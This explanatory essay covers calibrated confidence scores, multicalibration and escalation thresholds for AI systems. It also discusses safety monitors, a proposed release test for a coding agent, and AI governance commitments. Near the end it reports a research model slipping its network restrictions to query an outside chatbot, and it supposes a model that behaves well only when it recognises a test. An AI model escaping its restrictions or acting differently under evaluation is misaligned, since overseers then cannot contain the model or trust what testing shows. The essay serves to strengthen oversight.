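*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that 1 − 1/*R* is the only threshold that minimises expected cost for a calibrated score. If the score is too high by a constant μ, the effective threshold falls to 1 − 1/*R* − μ. On holidays μ is 0.76, which puts the effective threshold below zero, so the holiday answers would go out unchecked even if the model were never right.

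### One set of scores for many costs

*R* varies between users. A wrong departure time may delay a commuter by ten minutes, but it may make someone on the way to the airport miss a flight. Scores that are calibrated within groups suit both users, because *R* affects only the threshold. The table shows the total loss over 10,000 questions, measured in reviews, when the railway applies the right threshold to each set of scores.

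| Cost of an error | Threshold | Uniform score | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 reviews | 50% | 754 | 694 |
| 4 reviews | 75% | 1,508 | 1,288 |
| 10 reviews | 90% | 3,770 | 3,070 |
| 30 reviews | 96.7% | 10,000 | 9,010 |
| 50 reviews | 98% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

At 30 reviews per error, the uniform score falls just below the threshold, so staff have to check every answer. With the corrected scores, they can still release the ordinary answers without review.

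Theorists call a predictor an omnipredictor if, for every cost function in some family, its scores support decisions about as good as those of the best rule in a comparison class. The proof that multicalibrated scores have this property is short when the choice is between acting and reviewing. Suppose a rival rule ignores the score, sends every case in some group *h* to a reviewer, and acts on the rest. If the scores are multicalibrated for *h* and calibrated overall, then among cases with score *v*, a fraction *v* of the answers are right both inside and outside *h*. Acting alone therefore costs *R*(1 − *v*) per case in either part, and a review costs 1. At each score level, the rival's average cost is a mixture of these two costs, while the threshold rule's is always the smaller one. This holds for every group in the class and every *R* at once.

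Gopalan, Kim and Reingold defined swap multicalibration and proved that it is equivalent to a swap version of omniprediction. In a related result, Gollakota and colleagues proved that standard multicalibration methods can efficiently produce one predictor whose built-in estimates of its loss are comparable to those of the best loss predictor in a chosen class, for infinitely many measures of loss.

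Real scores are only approximately calibrated, and the group's mass matters again. If calibration error stays within a mass-weighted tolerance of ε for both the whole population and the cases outside *h*, the threshold rule's loss can exceed the rival's by up to 2*R*ε per case. For *R* = 4 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.08 reviews. The uniform score meets this tolerance, and its loss is 0.022 reviews per question higher than that of a rule that sends every holiday answer to staff. This difference is well within the bound, but it amounts to 2.2 reviews per holiday question.

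A within-group tolerance gives a more useful bound. The threshold rule makes the wrong choice only if the threshold lies between the score and the true accuracy, and the extra loss, measured in reviews, is then at most *R* times the gap between them. For a group with a gap of 0.05, the extra loss per case is at most 0.2 reviews when an error is as bad as four reviews, and at most 5 when it is as bad as 100. More serious errors therefore require a tighter tolerance, and reducing it from 5 percentage points to half a point can take 100 times as many labelled cases.

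### What the reviewer has to know

So far the reviewer has always been right. If the reviewer is right with probability *r*, a review costs 1 + *R*(1 − *r*) once we count the errors that remain, and the threshold for acting alone becomes

$$p>r-\frac{1}{R}.$$

At *R* = 4, checking a holiday answer is worthwhile only if the reviewer is right more than 45% of the time. Staff with the holiday timetable easily exceed that. Staff who consult the same weekday timetable as the model are right 20% of the time, so a review raises the expected loss on each holiday question from 3.2 to 4.2. The corrected score is still useful in that case, because the model can decline to answer and tell the passenger to check at the station.

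A review is therefore valuable when the reviewer has information that the model lacks. Gollakota and colleagues point out that a model can be multicalibrated for complicated functions of its inputs and still fail to be for simple functions of inputs it doesn't have. As an illustration, they cite work by Alur and colleagues (2024) on using human judgements to improve a model's predictions.

The railway can test its reviewers in the same way. It takes holiday answers that all scored 0.20 and whose outcomes are known, then counts how many right and wrong ones each reviewer rejects. A reviewer who rejects 76 of 80 wrong answers and one of 20 right ones knows something the score does not capture. A reviewer who rejects a tenth of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones adds no information beyond the score, however experienced they are. The test has to use the exceptions, because a reviewer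 who is right on 95% of all questions may be no better than the model on holidays.

### When the number of reviews is fixed

Many operators can't hire more reviewers when the threshold flags more answers than their staff can check. If staff have time to check only 1% of answers, which ones they check depends on the order of the confidence scores, not their values.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares a model that may abstain with an ideal one that abstains first on the cases it would get wrong. If overall accuracy is *a* and the model answers a share *c* of cases, with *c* larger than *a*, the ideal accuracy on those cases is *a*/*c*. For the timetable model with 1% of answers under review, this is 0.9623/0.99, or 97.2%. With the uniform score, answers can only be chosen for review at random, which leaves accuracy at 96.2%.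 Using the corrected scores to pick out the holidays raises it to 97.0%.

Corrections that keep the scores in the same order can't close this gap. In experiments on images from 100 categories, temperature scaling improved calibration but hardly changed the gap. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced it most, because averaging reorders the cases. The gap widened when the test images differed more from the training images, for example when tissue samples came from a different hospital.

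Rabanser and Papernot also argue that if no second model can predict a model's mistakes better than its own confidence does, the model is effectively multicalibrated and close to ideal. But such a model is not always close to ideal. When nothing in the questions reveals the holidays, no second model can beat the uniform score, yet the unchecked answers are still a full point less accurate than the ideal.

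In *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a small model operates a computer and hands difficult tasks to a stronger one. The system decides when to hand over a task by checking whether the small model's internal representation looks more like its past failures or its past successes. The engineers set the threshold based only on a fixed budget, so that a chosen share of reference tasks gets handed over. With one of the small models, the system completed 73.7% of tasks and cost 19% less than using the strong model throughout, which completed 72.9%.

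This design is easy to set up because it needs no calibrated probabilities. But an operator who chooses the escalation rate to fit a budget can't tell from that rate whether one more handover would be worth its cost. And a group whose failures look like past successes would rarely trigger a handover at any budget.

### When language models decide for themselves

An AI agent that acts without asking has decided not to escalate, even if no one gave it a threshold for escalating. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds eight language models use in practice. The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether readers judged a comment toxic, and then chose to act on the prediction or pass it to a person.

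Each case came with a statement of how accurate a simple rule was on cases of that kind, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. The researchers varied this figure, fitted a line to the escalation rates, and defined a model's threshold as the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The prompt did not mention costs. The last column gives the cost of an error that would justify each threshold.

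| Model | Threshold | Implied cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | No finite cost |

The thresholds didn't follow model size or family. An operator who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get an agent that acts as if errors were a fifth as harmful. None of the eight models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the figures may not apply to those models, but their thresholds would still need to be measured.

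The researchers then removed the accuracy statement and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. Across 304 combinations of model and kind of case, the models were overconfident in 66%. The method is indirect, since it assumes that removing the statement changes only the model's estimate, not its caution. Still, the results for GPT-5-mini show why averages are not enough. Its inferred estimate averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but on individual kinds of case the estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

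Telling a model how bad an error is relative to a review helped only under some conditions. When an error counted as much as four reviews, Qwen3.5-9B made the better choice under that weighting 62.0% of the time by default, 63.9% when the prompt stated the weighting, and 61.9% when the model could reason at length first. With both the stated weighting and reasoning, it reached 78.8%. GPT-5-mini improved from 64.7% by default to 75.8% with the weighting alone and 87.1% with both.

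Fine-tuning worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the stated accuracy, compute the expected cost and compare it with the cost of a review. The model then made the lower-cost choice in all but one borderline case, even on a set of film preferences it had not trained on. Without the accuracy statement, it made up a figure, and its success rate fell to about 84%. A model can thus learn the arithmetic, but someone has to supply an accuracy figure for the group, and if that figure is wrong, the decision may be wrong too.

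### Alarms with a single threshold

A monitor can make a similar decision while the model is still writing. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), a second model, the verifier, scores the safety of the output after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. To limit false alarms to a rate ε, the researchers take *n* labelled safe outputs and choose the highest threshold for which

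$$\frac{n}{n+1}\cdot(\text{share of safe outputs that trigger an alarm})+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\varepsilon.$$

The false-alarm rate on new outputs is then at most ε, averaged over possible samples. A stricter version of this guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. The same approach can limit missed detections instead.

On mathematics problems, this simple monitor flagged wrong solutions after about half the steps. More elaborate methods flagged them later but caught more of them. The monitor's success depended mostly on the verifier. With a verifier trained for the task, it caught nearly all harmful outputs in one dataset, but with the general-purpose Llama Guard it caught fewer than 80% in another. The writing model's own token probabilities worked poorly in place of a verifier. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, they caught roughly half of one model's wrong solutions, while a dedicated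 verifier caught over 90%.

The guarantee requires labelled outputs that resemble those in use, and it holds on average over all of them. Suppose the railway limits missed errors to 5%. The monitor could then miss about 19 of the timetable model's 377 errors, and if all 19 concerned holidays, it would miss 24% of the 80 holiday errors. A separate threshold for holidays would prevent this. By the formula above, setting a group's threshold for a 5% limit on missed errors requires at least 19 labelled errors from that group, the same minimum as for a 95% prediction set. If the model is wrong on 80% of holiday questions, about 24 labelled questions would provide 19 errors. For a group with a 1% error rate, about 1,900 would be needed.

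### What a release requirement would state

Decisions about single outputs can rely on group scores only if someone has checked those scores before release. A usable requirement would specify the groups, the smallest group it covers, the error it allows within each group and the number of labelled cases behind each result. It would also need a default for groups with too little data, or an untested group would be treated like one that passed.

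Take a frontier model that works as a coding agent for a large company and writes 200,000 changes to its software each month. A tool scores the probability that each change is correct. Suppose a faulty change costs ten reviews on average, so the agent acts alone at scores of 0.90 and above, and that the scores of those changes average 0.95 in every group. The requirement might look like this:

| Item | Requirement |
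|---|---|
| Correct change | An expert accepts it, and nobody has to reverse it within 30 days |
| Named groups | Changes to access permissions; to stored data; to payment code; to code without automatic tests; all others |
| Minimum mass | 0.1% of all changes |
| Tolerance | Among changes the agent would make alone, accuracy at most 5 points below the average score in each group |
| Labelled cases | 500 such changes per group, chosen at random within it, with at most 34 faulty |
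| Default | A person reviews every change in any group that is too small, untested or has failed |

When the average score is 0.95, the tolerance requires an accuracy of at least 90%, because at 90% acting without review costs as much as a review.

The limit of 34 faulty changes allows for chance variation in the sample. A group with a true error rate of 10% or more would pass less than 1% of the time, so the chance of wrongly passing any of the five groups is below 5%. A group with a true error rate of 5% would pass about 97% of the time. These figures assume the 500 changes are independent.

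The whole test takes 2,500 expert labels. It covers only one range of scores, so a company whose departments face very different costs would need to test more ranges.

The minimum mass reflects how long the data take to collect. A group with 0.1% of changes produces 200 a month, and if half of them score above 0.90, collecting 500 of those takes five months. Until then the default applies, but the groups with the least data also take the least work to review in full. Reviewing all 200 changes a month adds only 0.1% of the agent's output to the reviewers' work, and ten such groups would add 1%.

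Review is the right default only if the reviewer can recognise a faulty change. If nobody at the company understands an old payment system better than the agent does, the agent should leave the code alone. If a mistake would be irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of some records, the company should block the action.

The test quickly becomes impractical as errors become more serious. If a faulty change to access permissions were as bad as having to do 100 reviews, the agent would need 99% accuracy to act alone, and it would pass only if a sample of 500 changes contained no faults. Even an agent that averages one such mistake in 500 would fail that test 63% of the time. For that group, permanent review is probably simpler than a larger test.

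An operator would have to repeat the test for each new version of the model or the scoring tool, but not when only the mix of work changes. If an audit finds another badly scored group, the operator should add it to the list.

### What companies and governments ask for now

OpenAI's main release condition is based on a model's capabilities. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

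OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A Japanese news report on it, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), describes a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each new stage. Outside testers also examine the most capable models before public release. Employees who use the company's coding tool must normally turn on Auto-Review, which assesses actions that look risky and refers them back to the user. Auto-Review is an escalation rule, so an auditor could measure how many harmful actions of each kind it lets through, much as in the table above.

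OpenAI also wants developers to prepare safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries. In a safety case, accuracy within named groups could be one piece of evidence for a claim such as "the monitor works on database commands as well as on ordinary code", but not for the claim that a model is safe overall.

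On December 3, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to form internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31 to monitor model safety. They also committed to set minimum standards by January 31, 2027 for internal controls meant to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The underlying accord is nonbinding, according to Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The announced milestones set dates but no accuracy levels. A list of groups and tolerances would fit naturally in the January standards.

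Legal requirements for frontier models mostly concern kinds of harm. OpenAI (2026) wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU AI Act. The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI says in it that emerging standards such as ISO 42001 also inform its approach. In a policy statement, the company announced its support for two California bills related to audits, one on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and the other on standards for AI auditors.

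The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring results by group. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, Annex IV requires the technical documentation to cover accuracy for specific groups of people as well as overall. But the exceptions that matter for a coding agent are kinds of task, and the Act sets no tolerance or sample size for groups of people or kinds of task.

None of these policies, commitments or laws requires multicalibration.

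### Four objections

**Catastrophes are too rare to label.** Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent cases without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. Nobody can collect labelled catastrophes at all, and no choice of groups solves this problem.

Developers can measure the less serious events that might precede a disaster. On September 20, 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, an OpenAI research model found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. Events like this and staged attempts to break out provide labels for testing a monitor on each kind of escape. Good results would show that the monitor catches the kinds of escape in the test, but not how likely a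 disaster is, so strict limits on what a model can access remain necessary however well the monitor scores.

**A capable model may behave differently when tested.** A guarantee from labelled cases depends on the model responding to the same input in the same way in testing and in use. Suppose an agent makes correct changes 99% of the time when it recognises a test and 80% otherwise. An audit that uses only recognisable tests would find 99% accuracy for every group, and adding more of these tests would only make that estimate more precise.

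The best remedy is to check and label a random sample of finished work from real use that the agent had no reason to treat as a test. Before release, a developer can replay records of real work, as OpenAI does with its coding tool. Using real work helps against a model that reacts to artificial-looking tests, but not against one that waits for a rare opportunity to misbehave, because the sample may contain no such opportunity. The confidence score would then be based on cases where the model had no reason to misbehave.

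**A certificate may give false assurance.** People are likely to remember that a model passed and forget which groups the test covered. A developer could make this worse by listing only groups on which the model does well. Reviewing groups without data by default helps, because they then don't count as successes. It also helps to publish the results for each group, including those where the model failed or there were too few cases.

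An auditor also needs enough access to choose the groups and select the cases. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. If the developer selects the cases, even a perfect result is weak evidence about the groups an independent auditor would have picked.

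Ordinary group-by-group testing is usually enough for a short list of named groups. The requirement for the coding agent is a test of this kind, and counting faulty changes in a sample of 500 doesn't require the general theory. Multicalibration is more useful when there are too many overlapping groups to test one by one, or when users apply different thresholds to the same scores because errors have different consequences for them. Even then, simpler corrections sometimes did as well in the experiments described earlier. A regulator should therefore specify the accuracy and tolerance within each group and let developers choose how to achieve them.
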